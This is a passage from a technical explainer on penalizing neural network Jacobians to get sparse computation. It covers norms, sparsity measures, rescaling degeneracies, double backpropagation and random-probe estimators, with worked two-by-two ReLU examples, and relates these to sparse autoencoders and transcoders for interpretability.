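# Penalizing the Jacobian to make neural network computation sparse

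## What a Jacobian measures and what it means to penalize it

The Jacobian of a function is the matrix of its partial derivatives. It has one row for each output and one column for each input, and each entry is the rate at which that output changes when that input changes slightly and the other inputs stay fixed. A neural network is also a function, for instance from the pixels of an image to a score for each possible label, so it has a Jacobian at nearly every input.

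A Jacobian penalty is a term added to a network's training loss, the number that training reduces. The term grows with the size of the Jacobian's entries, so training favours networks with smaller derivatives. Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun used one as early as 1992, under the name double backpropagation. Researchers have used such penalties with two aims. The older aim is stability, meaning that the outputs barely change when the input changes a little. The other is sparsity, meaning that each output responds to only a few of the inputs, which would give a person studying the network fewer dependencies to trace.

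### Partial derivatives and the chain rule

If we raise an input x₂ by a small amount δ and hold the other inputs fixed, the change in an output y₁ divided by δ approaches the partial derivative ∂y₁/∂x₂ as δ shrinks to zero. The Jacobian J collects these partial derivatives for every pair of output and input (Blondel and Roulet, 2024, *The Elements of Differentiable Programming*).

For small steps, the Jacobian replaces a complicated function with a linear one. If ε is a small change to the input x, then

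f(x + ε) ≈ f(x) + J(x)ε,

with an error that shrinks like the square of ε. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, start from this formula: the larger the entries of J, the further a small disturbance of the input can push the output. Note that these are derivatives with respect to the input. Training relies on derivatives as well, but with respect to the network's weights (its adjustable numbers), and it is easy to mix the two up.

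A network is a chain of simple operations. It can be drawn as a computational graph, with variables as nodes and an edge wherever one variable feeds directly into another. The chain rule builds the Jacobian of the whole network from the Jacobians of its steps. If the network applies f and then g, its Jacobian at x is the Jacobian of g at f(x) times the Jacobian of f at x. Two facts from Blondel and Roulet cover most steps in a basic network. A linear map that sends x to Ax has the Jacobian A at every point. A function that acts on each coordinate separately has a diagonal Jacobian, because each output coordinate depends only on the matching input coordinate.

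### A two-by-two ReLU network

Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs. It multiplies the input by a weight matrix W₁, applies a ReLU to each of the two results, and multiplies by a second weight matrix W₂. The ReLU (rectified linear unit) passes positive numbers through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Its derivative is 1 for a unit that is active and 0 for a unit that is off. Write D for the diagonal matrix of these ones and zeros. By the chain rule,

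J = W₂ D W₁.

Now let W₁ and W₂ both have the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). One hidden unit then receives x₁ + x₂ (call it the sum unit) and the other receives x₁ − x₂ (the difference unit). Here is what happens at two inputs:

| | x = (2, 1) | x = (1, 2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden units before the ReLU | (3, 1) | (3, −1) |
| Hidden units after the ReLU | (3, 1) | (3, 0) |
| Diagonal of D | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
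| Output | (4, 2) | (3, 3) |
| Rows of J | (2, 0) and (0, 2) | (1, 1) and (1, 1) |

Although no weight in this network is zero, its Jacobian is sparse at (2, 1), where each output responds to only one input. At (1, 2) the Jacobian is dense, and each output responds to both inputs.

The zeros at (2, 1) come from cancellation. Each entry of J is a sum over paths through the active hidden units, where each path contributes the weight into its unit times the weight out of it. The path from x₂ to y₁ through the sum unit contributes 1 × 1 = 1, and the path through the difference unit contributes −1 × 1 = −1, so the entry is zero. At (1, 2) the difference unit is off, so only the path through the sum unit remains and the entry is 1. The sparsity of J therefore depends on the input as well as the weights.

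*Exact Spectral Norm Regularization for Neural Networks* (Johansson, Engsner and colleagues, 2022) gives the same product for a ReLU network of any depth, with a 0/1 diagonal matrix between each weight matrix and the next. Such a network divides its input space into regions, and J is constant inside each one. The small network here has four regions, with borders along the lines x₁ = x₂ and x₁ = −x₂. J is all zeros in the region where both hidden units are off. J does not exist on the borders, because the ReLU is not differentiable at zero.

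A zero in J therefore applies only to small changes. At (2, 1), y₁ = 4. Raising x₂ by 0.1 leaves y₁ at exactly 4, as the Jacobian predicts, but raising x₂ by 2 moves the input across a border to (2, 3), where y₁ = 5.

### Adding the penalty to a loss

In its usual form the penalized loss is

total loss = task loss + λ × (average of ‖J(x)‖² over the data).

The task loss measures how badly the network performs, for example how often and how confidently it mislabels images. The norm ‖J‖ is a single number for the overall size of the matrix, and λ is a coefficient the experimenter picks. Hoffman and colleagues use the squared Frobenius norm, which is the sum of the squared entries of J, and average it over each batch of training examples. Johansson and colleagues allow any norm, squared or not. The choice of norm affects whether training produces a small Jacobian or a sparse one.

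For the two-by-two network, the squared Frobenius norm is 4 + 4 = 8 at (2, 1) and 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 at (1, 2). If these two points were the whole dataset, the penalty would add 6λ to the loss. If training shrinks every weight by a tenth, each entry of J falls to 81% of its old value and the average squared norm falls from 6 to about 3.9. But the output at (2, 1) also falls, from (4, 2) to (3.24, 1.62), and if (4, 2) was the right answer, the task loss rises. λ sets how training trades off the penalty against the task loss.

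The Jacobian penalty has to be combined with a task loss, because a function that ignores its input has a Jacobian of zero and so minimizes the penalty. Rifai, Vincent and colleagues (2011) make this point about their own penalty in *Contractive Auto-Encoders*. They train an autoencoder, a network that turns its input into an internal code and then rebuilds the input from the code. The penalty alone would favour a useless constant code, but the need to rebuild the input prevents this.

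J can cover the whole network or only part of it. Hoffman and colleagues take it from the input image to the scores for each label. Rifai and colleagues take it from the input to the hidden code, leaving the reconstruction step out of the penalty. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (Farnik, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) takes it between two hidden codes, one on each side of a single layer of a language model. *DREG* (Martnishn, 2026) penalizes every layer separately, using the squared Frobenius norm of each layer's own Jacobian. It computes this norm by summing, over the layer's units, the squared slope of the activation function times the squared length of the unit's row of weights. In a sweep of 960 runs with small networks, average test accuracy was slightly higher with this penalty (76.70%) than with no regularizer (76.27%).

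Depending on these choices, the Jacobian of the same network at the same input can be sparse or dense. In the two-by-two example, the Jacobian from the input to the hidden units is DW₁. At (2, 1), DW₁ has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), with no zeros, while the Jacobian from input to output is sparse. At (1, 2), DW₁ has rows (1, 1) and (0, 0), so half its entries are zero, while the Jacobian from input to output is dense.

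### MLP layers, sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Farnik and colleagues study sparsity in large language models, nearly all of which are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each token position. Each layer updates that vector twice (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*). First, an attention step brings in information from other positions. Then the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer processes each position separately and adds its result to the vector.

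A classic MLP layer is a larger version of the two-by-two network. It applies a linear map, then a nonlinearity that acts on each hidden unit separately, then a second linear map, with constant offsets at both maps. Farnik and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open models whose nonlinearity is the GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU. The Jacobian is still W₂DW₁, but the diagonal of D contains the slopes of the GELU instead of ones and zeros.

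The neurons (hidden units) of an MLP layer often each respond to many unrelated concepts, which makes them hard to interpret one at a time. A common alternative is to use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which approximates a vector from inside the model as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary. In the standard version, described in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), an encoder (a linear map and a ReLU) turns the vector x into a much longer code z, whose coordinates are called latents, and a linear decoder turns z back into an estimate of x. The loss is the squared error of that estimate plus a coefficient times the sum of the latents' absolute values, a term that drives most latents to zero.

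That sparsity term also shrinks latents that should be active, and the experimenter has to tune its coefficient by trial and error to get a given number of active latents. Gao and colleagues replaced it with TopK, a rule from *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2013) that keeps the k largest latents and sets the others to zero. They used it to train an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations. More recently, *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) adds further sparsity terms to TopK autoencoders for vision models. TopK's derivative is much like that of the ReLU in the small example. Once TopK has selected its k latents, its Jacobian is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each latent it keeps and a 0 for each one it drops.

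A transcoder has the same architecture as an SAE, but it is trained to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, whereas an SAE reconstructs its own input. A transcoder can therefore replace the MLP layer with a much wider one in which few hidden units are active at once. Dunefsky and colleagues train one transcoder per layer. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes cross-layer transcoders as also predicting contributions to the outputs of all later MLP layers.

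SAEs and transcoders have become the dominant way to break a language model's internals into readable parts, according to *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), though supervised methods often beat them in applications. It is now somewhat unclear how much a transcoder improves on the neurons it replaces. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 public transcoders and found that about half of the active latents in late layers each match one neuron of the original MLP layer in both input and output direction.

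### Sparse activations and sparse computation

An SAE makes activations sparse, meaning that only a few of its latents are active at a time. Sparse computation instead means that each variable depends on only a few others. If we train one SAE on an MLP layer's input and another on its output, both codes will be sparse, but neither SAE's training limits how many input latents affect a given output latent.

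Farnik and colleagues explain why this matters by comparison with Python functions. A person can reason about a function that takes 5 arguments, but one that takes 32,000 is close to hopeless, even if every argument has a clear name. An SAE of ordinary size has roughly 32,000 latents, 32 for each of the 1,000 coordinates of the model's vector. That number of arguments is a worst case over all possible text. With TopK and k = 32, at most 32 input latents are on at any one token, so an output latent has at most 32 live arguments there. But the 32 change from token to token, so someone who wants to know what the output latent computes in general has to account for every input latent that can be on.

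Neither kind of sparsity implies the other, as the two-by-two network shows. At (2, 1), both hidden units are on, so the activations are dense, but each output depends locally on only one input. At (1, 2), one of the two hidden units is off, so the activations are sparser, but each output depends on both inputs. In transcoders, a less artificial case, few latents are on at once, but each is computed from the whole dense input vector and contributes to the whole dense output vector.

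Researchers disagree about whether language models already compute sparsely. *Sparse or Dense?* (2026) estimated how much of a model's computation each generated token requires, and found no evidence that sparse computation is pervasive. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that circuits are sparse when their nodes are neurons. The two results may be compatible, because a circuit is only the part of the computational graph responsible for one behaviour. A model could use a small circuit for each behaviour and still need a large share of its graph to produce a token. Sparsity also depends on which variables are chosen as the graph's nodes. Farnik and colleagues use this freedom to learn variables with sparse connections between them. Their Jacobian sparse autoencoder (JSAE) is a pair of SAEs trained jointly, with a penalty on the Jacobian between their codes.

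## A small Jacobian and a sparse Jacobian are different things

In the two-by-two ReLU network, the usual squared Frobenius penalty is twice as large for the sparse Jacobian at (2, 1) as for the dense one at (1, 2). The absolute values of the entries sum to 4 in both Jacobians, so a penalty on that sum does not distinguish them.

A Frobenius penalty sums the squares of the Jacobian's entries. If an entry of 1 splits into two entries of 0.5, that sum falls from 1 to 0.5, while the sum of absolute values stays at 1. So, as far as the task allows, the penalty favors spreading a dependency over many inputs, which makes the Jacobian less sparse.

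### What each norm rewards

Three of the common norms depend only on a matrix's singular values. A matrix turns the unit circle into an ellipse (in higher dimensions, a sphere into an ellipsoid), and the singular values are the lengths of the ellipse's half-axes. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values.

The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, so penalizing it shrinks all of them and lowers sensitivity in every direction. The spectral norm is only the largest singular value. Johansson and colleagues explain that this is the maximum rate at which the output can change, so penalizing it improves the worst case. *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning* (2017) draws the same contrast for weight matrices, noting that a spectral penalty does not shrink a matrix much in the directions perpendicular to the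 one it stretches most.

The two norms cannot be far apart when the rank is low. *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks* (2016) relies on the inequality

‖J‖²_F / rank(J) ≤ ‖J‖²_spectral ≤ ‖J‖²_F

to justify the Frobenius norm as a cheaper substitute for the spectral norm. A classifier with ten labels has a Jacobian of rank ten at most, so its Frobenius norm is at most √10 ≈ 3.2 times its spectral norm.

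The nuclear norm of a matrix is the sum of its singular values. *Nuclear Norm Regularization for Deep Learning* (Scarvelis and Solomon, 2024) penalizes the nuclear norm of the Jacobian to get Jacobians of low rank. The penalty drives singular values to zero, just as an L1 penalty drives entries to zero. A function with a low-rank Jacobian responds to small changes along only a few directions. Those directions need not align with the input coordinates, so a low-rank Jacobian may contain no zeros.

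The remaining norms depend on how magnitude is spread across the entries. L0 (not strictly a norm) measures sparsity literally, by counting the nonzero entries. *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (Hurley and Rickard, 2008) points out that L0 is useless for training by gradients because a tiny entry counts as much as a large one, so the derivative of the count carries no information. The usual substitute is the entrywise L1 norm. Its slope is the same for small entries as for large ones, so it keeps pushing small entries toward zero, whereas the push from a squared penalty weakens as entries shrink.

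The row-grouped norm, or L2,1 norm, is the sum of the Euclidean lengths of a matrix's rows. *Alleviating Limited Effectiveness and Multi-Class Collapse in Deep Graph-level Clustering* (2026) proves that adding this penalty to a convex loss sets whole rows of a weight matrix exactly to zero when they contribute too little to reducing the loss. Neural network losses are generally not convex, so the penalty only tends to have this effect on a network's Jacobian. A zero row in a Jacobian means that the corresponding output does not respond to any input. Grouping by columns instead would remove inputs. Neither version makes the remaining rows or columns sparse. *MOSAIC* (2026), a method for finding modules in scientific time series, describes the column version as controlling a column's magnitude but not its shape.

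### The same size in different coordinates

Let A be the identity matrix, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let

B = (1/√2) [[1, 1], [1, −1]].

Flipping one axis of A and then rotating by 45 degrees gives B. Each output depends on one input in A and on both inputs in B. Two more matrices, C and D, help distinguish the other norms. C has rows (1, 1) and (0, 0), and D has all four entries equal to 1/√2.

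| Norm | A | B | C | D | 0.1B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frobenius | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0.14 |
| Spectral | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0.1 |
| Nuclear | 2 | 2 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0.2 |
| Entrywise L1 | 2 | 2.83 | 2 | 2.83 | 0.28 |
| Row-grouped | 2 | 2 | 1.41 | 2 | 0.2 |
| L0 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

A and B have the same Frobenius, spectral and nuclear norms, because rotations and flips do not change singular values. Their L1 norms differ, so L1 depends on the choice of coordinates. Rotating the inputs does not change the row-grouped norm, but rotating the outputs can. For example, a 45-degree rotation of the outputs turns C into D and raises the row-grouped norm from 1.41 to 2.

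Dependence on coordinates is useful when the aim is to choose good coordinates. *Local Disentanglement in Variational Auto-Encoders Using Jacobian $L_1$ Regularization* (Rhodes and Lee, 2021) studies the variational autoencoder, a network that learns to generate images from a short code. The network's standard loss already acts much like a weighted squared penalty on the generator's Jacobian. When two singular values are equal, that penalty is the same for a code and a rotated version of it. One of the paper's datasets is designed to have this problem. Each image shows three identical dots, so moving any one of them changes the image as much as moving another. A code with separate coordinates for each dot corresponds to A, and one whose coordinates each move several dots corresponds to B. Rhodes and Lee add an L1 penalty on the Jacobian to favor the first kind of code.

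But an L1 penalty favours sparsity only if something else fixes the size of the matrix. The L1 norm of 0.1B is 0.28, about a seventh of A's, even though 0.1B has no zero entries. The penalty can therefore be lower for a small dense Jacobian than for a larger sparse one.

A Frobenius penalty can also lower the L1 norm without making the Jacobian sparse. Hoffman and colleagues note that for I inputs and C outputs, the L1 norm lies between ‖J‖_F and √(IC) ‖J‖_F. On MNIST, a dataset of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits with ten labels, their penalty cut the Frobenius norm from 32.9 to 1.1 while test accuracy stayed at about 99%. By the inequality, the largest possible L1 norm fell from about 2,900 to about 97, regardless of how many entries were zero.

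Sparse activations can also make Jacobian entries small. *Saturating Auto-Encoders* (2013) observes that a contractive autoencoder explicitly encourages small Jacobian entries, whereas a sparse autoencoder encourages activations of zero. If those zeros fall on a flat part of the nonlinearity, the corresponding derivatives are small too. Sparse weights, however, don't guarantee a sparse Jacobian. For example, the matrices [[1, 0], [1, 0]] and [[1, 1], [0, 0]] are each half zeros, but their product, in that order, has no zeros.

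### Telling sparser from smaller

Suppose training has lowered a Jacobian penalty, and we want to know whether the Jacobian is now sparse or just small. Here are four scores for A, B, 0.1B and A′, where A′ is A with its first row multiplied by ten. A lower ratio of L1 to L2 (the Frobenius norm) indicates a sparser matrix, as does a higher kurtosis or Gini index.

| Measure | A | B | 0.1B | A′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
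| Entries above 0.1 in size | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| L1/L2 | 1.41 | 2 | 2 | 1.09 |
| Kurtosis | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| Gini index | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |

Counting entries above a threshold is the simplest method, and Farnik and colleagues use it as their main one, often with a threshold of 0.01. They need a threshold because nothing in their method makes the Jacobian entries between active latents exactly zero. But at a threshold of 0.1, 0.1B scores as perfectly sparse. Farnik and colleagues raise this objection themselves, using two bell curves centred on zero that differ only in width. If the standard deviations are 0.02 and 0.005, about 62% of entries in the first exceed 0.01 in magnitude, against about 5% in the second. Their finding that trained language models have sparser Jacobians than randomly initialized ones also rests on threshold counts, so the same doubt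 applies to it.

Dividing the L1 norm by the L2 norm removes the overall scale, so B and 0.1B get the same score. The ratio is still hard to compare across matrices of different sizes. It is √n for n equal nonzero entries, so a wider layer looks denser, and adding zeros to a matrix does not change the ratio.

Hurley and Rickard tested fifteen measures against six criteria, most of them borrowed from the study of wealth inequality. One criterion is that taking from a large entry and giving to a smaller one should reduce sparsity. L1 fails this because it only measures the total. Moving 1 from the largest entry of (0, 1, 3, 5) to the second smallest gives (0, 2, 3, 4), and both add up to 9. Kurtosis, which they define as the sum of fourth powers over the square of the sum of squares, also fails. Changing (0.3, 1, 2) to (0.31, 0.99, 2) makes the two smaller entries more equal but raises kurtosis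 from 0.656 to 0.659. The largest entries dominate kurtosis, and it stays low until a vector is very sparse. A vector with n equal nonzero entries has a kurtosis of 1/n, so going from 1,000 such entries to 100 raises it only from 0.001 to 0.01.

The Gini index, the standard measure of wealth inequality, was the only one of the fifteen measures to meet all six criteria. The Hoyer measure, which rescales the L1/L2 ratio to run from 0 to 1, failed only the criterion that duplicating a vector should leave its score unchanged. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) used both, instead of counting changed pixels, to measure the sparsity of image changes that fool a classifier.

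Farnik and colleagues used another check, comparing several Lp norms of the same Jacobian. The Lp norm raises each entry's absolute value to the power p, adds the results and takes the p-th root, so a higher p gives more weight to the largest entries. If all the entries shrink by the same factor, every Lp norm shrinks by that factor too, as happens from B to 0.1B. If the Jacobian becomes sparser, L1 should fall while L4 and above hold steady. On one layer of a small Pythia model, they found that their penalty made the Jacobian slightly smaller and much sparser. This is better evidence than the threshold count, though the highest norms depend almost entirely on a handful of entries.

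A′ is sparser than A by the L1/L2 ratio, kurtosis and Gini index, even though the dependencies are the same. Multiplying one row of A by ten amounts to changing the units of one output, say from centimetres to millimetres. This sensitivity to units seems a serious weakness for language model features, which have no natural units.

### The rescaling escape

Training can also lower a penalty without doing anything useful, by rescaling the hidden units. Suppose the penalty covers only the first part of the two-by-two network, from the inputs to the hidden units. At (2, 1) the squared Frobenius norm of that Jacobian, DW₁, is 4. Dividing W₁ by 10 and multiplying W₂ by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged, because ReLU preserves positive scaling, but the penalty drops to 0.04. An L1 penalty would drop from 4 to 0.4. This rescaling doesn't change a penalty on the full Jacobian W₂DW₁, because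 the two factors cancel. The problem arises when the inputs or outputs of the penalized Jacobian are an internal representation.

*Tripod* (Hsu, Hamid and colleagues, 2024) studies a penalty on the mixed second derivatives of an image decoder. Training can reduce this penalty trivially by scaling activations down or latents up. The penalized activations did shrink in the experiments, a sign that this happens in practice.

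One remedy is to fix the norm of some of the weights. *Layerwise Decoupling for Stable Structured Sparsification of Fully Connected Layers* (Kulick, Petrosyan and Tang, 2026) puts a grouped penalty on each hidden unit's outgoing weights and fixes the joint norm of its incoming weights and bias at one. A ReLU network can still represent every function it could without this constraint.

The Jacobian penalized in a JSAE relates two learned codes, so training could reduce the penalty by rescaling either one. It could shrink the input SAE's decoder and enlarge the input latents to compensate, or shrink the output latents and enlarge the output SAE's decoder. Farnik and colleagues prevent both by rescaling every decoder vector to length one after each training step. Contractive autoencoders instead use tied weights, meaning the decoder's weight matrix is the transpose of the encoder's, so shrinking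 one shrinks the other and harms the reconstruction.

Penalizing both parts of the network also closes the escape, but two penalties that each favor low sensitivity then combine into one that favors low rank. If two numbers u and v must have the product a, the smallest possible value of ½(u² + v²) is |a|, reached when u and v are equal in size. Scarvelis and Solomon prove a version of this for functions. When a network consists of two parts that can each be any smooth function, penalizing half the sum of the squared Frobenius norms of their Jacobians is equivalent to penalizing the nuclear norm of the whole network's Jacobian, which favors low rank.

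A last option is to build the normalization into the penalty. *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* (2026) penalizes the overlap between the effects of two groups of latents, divided by the squared sizes of both Jacobians, so shrinking the Jacobians barely lowers the penalty. Hsu and colleagues go further by multiplying each second derivative by the standard deviations of the latents involved, then dividing the unwanted terms by the total. Their penalty does not change when any single latent or activation is rescaled, a property that the sparsity scores lack on A′.

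### Sparse at each input, or one pattern for all inputs

A Jacobian can be sparse at every input even if the connections change from one input to another. Suppose a network's Jacobian is A on half of its inputs and the swapped matrix [[0, 1], [1, 0]] on the other half. At any one input, each output depends on a single input coordinate, but over the whole dataset each output depends on both. The average L1 penalty is 2, the same as if the Jacobian were A everywhere. Averaging each entry's absolute value over the dataset before summing also gives 2, so neither penalty distinguishes the two cases.

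The penalty has to group each derivative's values across the data to produce one shared pattern. *Nonparametric sparsity and regularization* (2012) does this for functions with a single output. It measures the size of each input variable's derivative across all data points, then adds up these sizes. *Nonparametric Linear Feature Learning in Regression Through Regularisation* (2023) explains that a function ignores a variable only if the derivative with respect to that variable is zero everywhere, so the derivative's values at all the data points belong in one group. If we take the root mean square of each Jacobian entry over the data and add up the results, the network with the fixed pattern scores 2 and the switching network scores 2.83.

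*MOSAIC* avoids the problem by changing the architecture. Its decoder adds up a separate function of each latent, and the paper measures a latent's influence on an output by comparing that function's values at +1 and −1. This gives one number per connection that applies to the whole dataset, but it can miss a dependency such as z², which has the same value at both points.

Rhodes and Lee accept the limitation. They expect that their penalty may pair latents with factors differently in different regions of the data, so they score their codes on small neighbourhoods as well as on the whole dataset.

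The JSAE penalty also applies to each token separately, and TopK selects different latents at each token. Still, the strength of a given connection seems to vary only moderately when both of its latents are active. In one layer of Pythia-410m, Farnik and colleagues recorded the Jacobian entry for each pair of latents at every token where both were active. The median pair had an average absolute entry of about 0.0007, and the median standard deviation across tokens was about 0.0003. This evidence is limited, because at least half of the pairs were active together six times or fewer.

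## How the penalty is computed during training, and what it costs

A Jacobian penalty takes more compute than an ordinary loss. Computing the whole matrix requires many passes through the network, and training also requires differentiating the penalty, which is already a function of derivatives, with respect to the weights.

Automatic differentiation, which computes the derivatives used in training, gives products of J with a vector rather than J itself. A backward pass takes a vector u of output weights and returns uᵀJ, so u = (1, 0, …, 0) gives the first row. A forward-mode pass takes a direction v in input space and returns Jv, so v = (1, 0, …, 0) gives the first column. Computing all of J therefore takes one backward pass per output or one forward-mode pass per input. For an MNIST classifier, this is 10 backward passes or 784 forward-mode passes per image.

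When a network turns one image into another, its input and output are both large, so computing the full Jacobian is slow whether it is done by rows or by columns. Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues (2026) train such networks on 32-by-32 images in *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment*. The Jacobian for each image has 1,024 rows and about a million entries, so storing it also limits the batch size.

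### Double backpropagation

Drucker and LeCun's double backpropagation avoids most of this computation by penalizing a single combination of the Jacobian's rows. The penalty is the squared length of the gradient of the task loss with respect to the input. By the chain rule, that gradient is uᵀJ, where u contains the derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs.

*A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (Etmann, 2019) breaks the computation into four passes. We can follow them on the two-by-two ReLU network at x = (2, 1), with u = (1, 0) for simplicity, so the penalty is the squared length of the first row of J.

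1. The forward pass computes the hidden units (3, 1) and the output (4, 2).
2. The backward pass starts from u = (1, 0). Multiplying by W₂ᵀ gives (1, 1), the ReLU slopes are both 1 and leave this unchanged, and multiplying by W₁ᵀ gives (2, 0). The penalty is 2² + 0² = 4.
3. The next pass differentiates the penalty through the backward pass, so it runs from the input end of the network to the output end. It starts from 2 × (2, 0) = (4, 0), and multiplying by W₁ gives (4, 4). Combining these vectors with the ones from the backward pass gives the weight gradients, which are [[4, 0], [4, 0]] for W₁ and [[4, 4], [0, 0]] for W₂.
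4. The last pass runs backward through the original forward pass. It accounts for the fact that the slopes of the nonlinearity depend on the hidden units' inputs, which depend on the weights.

With a ReLU and a linear output layer, the slopes are constant within each region of input space, so the fourth pass contributes nothing. The gradient therefore doesn't account for the borders between regions. In the two-by-two network, the squared Frobenius norm halves when the difference unit switches off, but the penalty's gradient doesn't point toward that change. The penalty also jumps when a change in the weights moves a border past a data point. Etmann argues that averaging over a batch smooths out these jumps, and shows this on a toy network fitted to a sine curve.

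*Differentiating Functions of the Jacobian with Respect to the Weights* (Flake and Pearlmutter, 1999) gives a general explanation of why this second derivative takes so little computation. The weight gradient of ½‖uᵀJ‖² equals the rate at which an ordinary weight gradient, that of u·f(x), changes as the input moves in the direction v = Jᵀu. In the example, the gradient of y₁ with respect to W₁ has two rows equal to (x₁, x₂). Moving x in the direction (2, 0) changes each row at the rate (2, 0), and doubling that to remove the ½ gives [[4, 0], [4, 0]] again. This avoids forming a matrix of second derivatives. The paper's algorithm takes a constant multiple of the time for an ordinary gradient and stores one extra variable for each variable in the network, which roughly doubles the memory.

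Etmann counts multiplications by a layer's weights, which take the most computation. An ordinary training step on a network with L layers takes 2L − 1 of them. Drucker and LeCun's penalty raises this to 4L − 1, because the backward pass that computes the penalty also serves the task loss. A penalty on some other combination of the Jacobian's rows takes 5L − 2 in general, or 4L − 1 with ReLUs and a linear output. For ten layers, the counts are 19 for ordinary training, 39 for Drucker and LeCun's penalty, and 48 for another combination in the general case. These figures assume that each nonlinearity acts on one coordinate at a time, which is not true of attention or layer normalization.

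A squared Frobenius penalty includes every row of J, so the exact method repeats most of this work for every output. With ten layers and ten outputs, the penalty alone takes 300 layer operations. For ReLU networks, Etmann reduces this to 219 by summing the contributions of all the outputs before a single shared final pass, while using about as much memory as one double backpropagation. This is still more than ten times the computation of an ordinary training step, and with ImageNet's 1,000 labels it would be about a thousand times as much.

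### Estimating the Frobenius norm with random probes

A random vector can replace the loop over outputs. Let v be a vector whose entries have mean zero and variance one and are uncorrelated, so that its covariance matrix is the identity. Expanding the squared length of Jv gives

‖Jv‖² = Σⱼ Σₖ vⱼ vₖ (JᵀJ)ⱼₖ.

The average of vⱼvₖ is 1 when j = k and 0 otherwise, so on average only the diagonal of JᵀJ contributes. The j-th diagonal entry is the squared length of column j of J, and these entries add up to the squared Frobenius norm, ‖J‖²_F. The squared length of a single product Jv is therefore an unbiased estimate of ‖J‖²_F. This method is Hutchinson's trace estimator, from 1989, applied to JᵀJ.

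The Jacobian of the two-by-two network at (1, 2) is J = [[1, 1], [1, 1]]. Each entry of the probe v is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. If the signs agree, Jv is (2, 2) or (−2, −2), and its squared length is 8. If they differ, Jv is zero. The mean squared length is 4, which correctly matches the sum of the squared entries of J, though no single probe gives 4.

The variance here is 16. For random signs, it depends only on the off-diagonal entries of JᵀJ, which measure how far the columns of J are from being perpendicular. At (2, 1), where J = [[2, 0], [0, 2]], every random-sign probe gives exactly 8. Gaussian probes have higher variances, 32 at (1, 2) and 64 at (2, 1). Random signs have the lowest variance only among probes with independent entries. A probe drawn uniformly from a circle of radius √2 has a variance of 8 at (1, 2) and 0 at (2, 1). *Jacobian-Adaptive Weighting for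 Stability* (2026), which uses a single random-sign probe to train simulators of physical systems, incorrectly describes random signs as the lowest-variance choice among all unbiased estimators.

Hoffman and colleagues used probes of this last kind in 2019, but in output space. They drew a unit vector v, computed vᵀJ with one backward pass, and multiplied its squared length by the number of outputs n. They proved that the variance of this estimate, divided by the square of the true value, is at most 2(n − 1)/(n + 2). For ten labels this bound is 1.5, so the standard deviation from a single probe can be 1.2 times the true value. Averaging over a batch reduces the error. With 100 images of similar Jacobian norm, the standard deviation of the average is at most about 12% of the true value.

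In MNIST experiments with batches of 100, one probe per image gave nearly the same test accuracy and Jacobian norm as the exact method. Training took about 1.3 times as long as without the penalty on a small network, and at most about twice as long on ResNet-18, a larger image classifier. *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017) had found that a random projection of the Jacobian worked as well as the full norm, but did not analyze the approximation error.

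These timings are lower than Etmann's counts suggest, probably because a small network leaves much of a GPU idle. *Jacobian-Adaptive Weighting for Stability* calls the added time and memory virtually negligible. That seems optimistic for a large network, because training has to run one extra pass to evaluate the penalty and then differentiate through that pass. *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2026), for example, keeps its random estimates in the computational graph so that they can be differentiated.

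Recent work has mostly kept the estimator and changed how to compute the product. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) gives one version with output probes and backward passes and another with input probes and forward-mode passes. Input probes let the experimenter leave a direction out of the penalty, by drawing only vectors perpendicular to it. *Disentangling 3D from Large Vision-Language Models for Controlled Portrait Generation* (2025) replaces the derivative with a finite difference. It adds Gaussian noise ε of standard deviation σ to the input and uses

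‖f(x + ε) − f(x)‖² / σ²,

whose mean approaches ‖J‖²_F as σ shrinks. This needs only forward passes, so training can use ordinary backpropagation. In exchange, the estimate has some bias at any fixed σ, for instance when the noise carries the input across a ReLU border. *Unrolled gradients in disguise* (2026) makes the same connection between a noise-based penalty and the Frobenius norm. With V probes the variance falls as 1/V.

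Other norms need more products. *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (Tsyganov, Frolov and colleagues, 2025) penalizes the effect of the most influential pixel, which is the length of the longest column of J when J has one row per output. The method uses random signs to estimate the diagonal of JᵀJ, picks the column with the largest entry, and computes that column's length exactly. With m probes this takes 2m + 1 products, each requiring about as much compute as a backward pass. An older iterative method doesn't average over random probes, but it returns 1 instead of 2 for the matrix [[2, 0], [0, 1]] about 30% of the time. Tsyganov and colleagues also tried updating the penalty only once every few training steps, and the penalty still outperformed the others with almost no slowdown.

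### Why the same trick fails for the L1 norm

Hoffman and colleagues chose the Frobenius norm over L1 because its square is a trace, which can be estimated with little compute using random probes. Summing the absolute values of the entries of Jv instead of their squares, with the same random probe v, estimates a norm other than L1.

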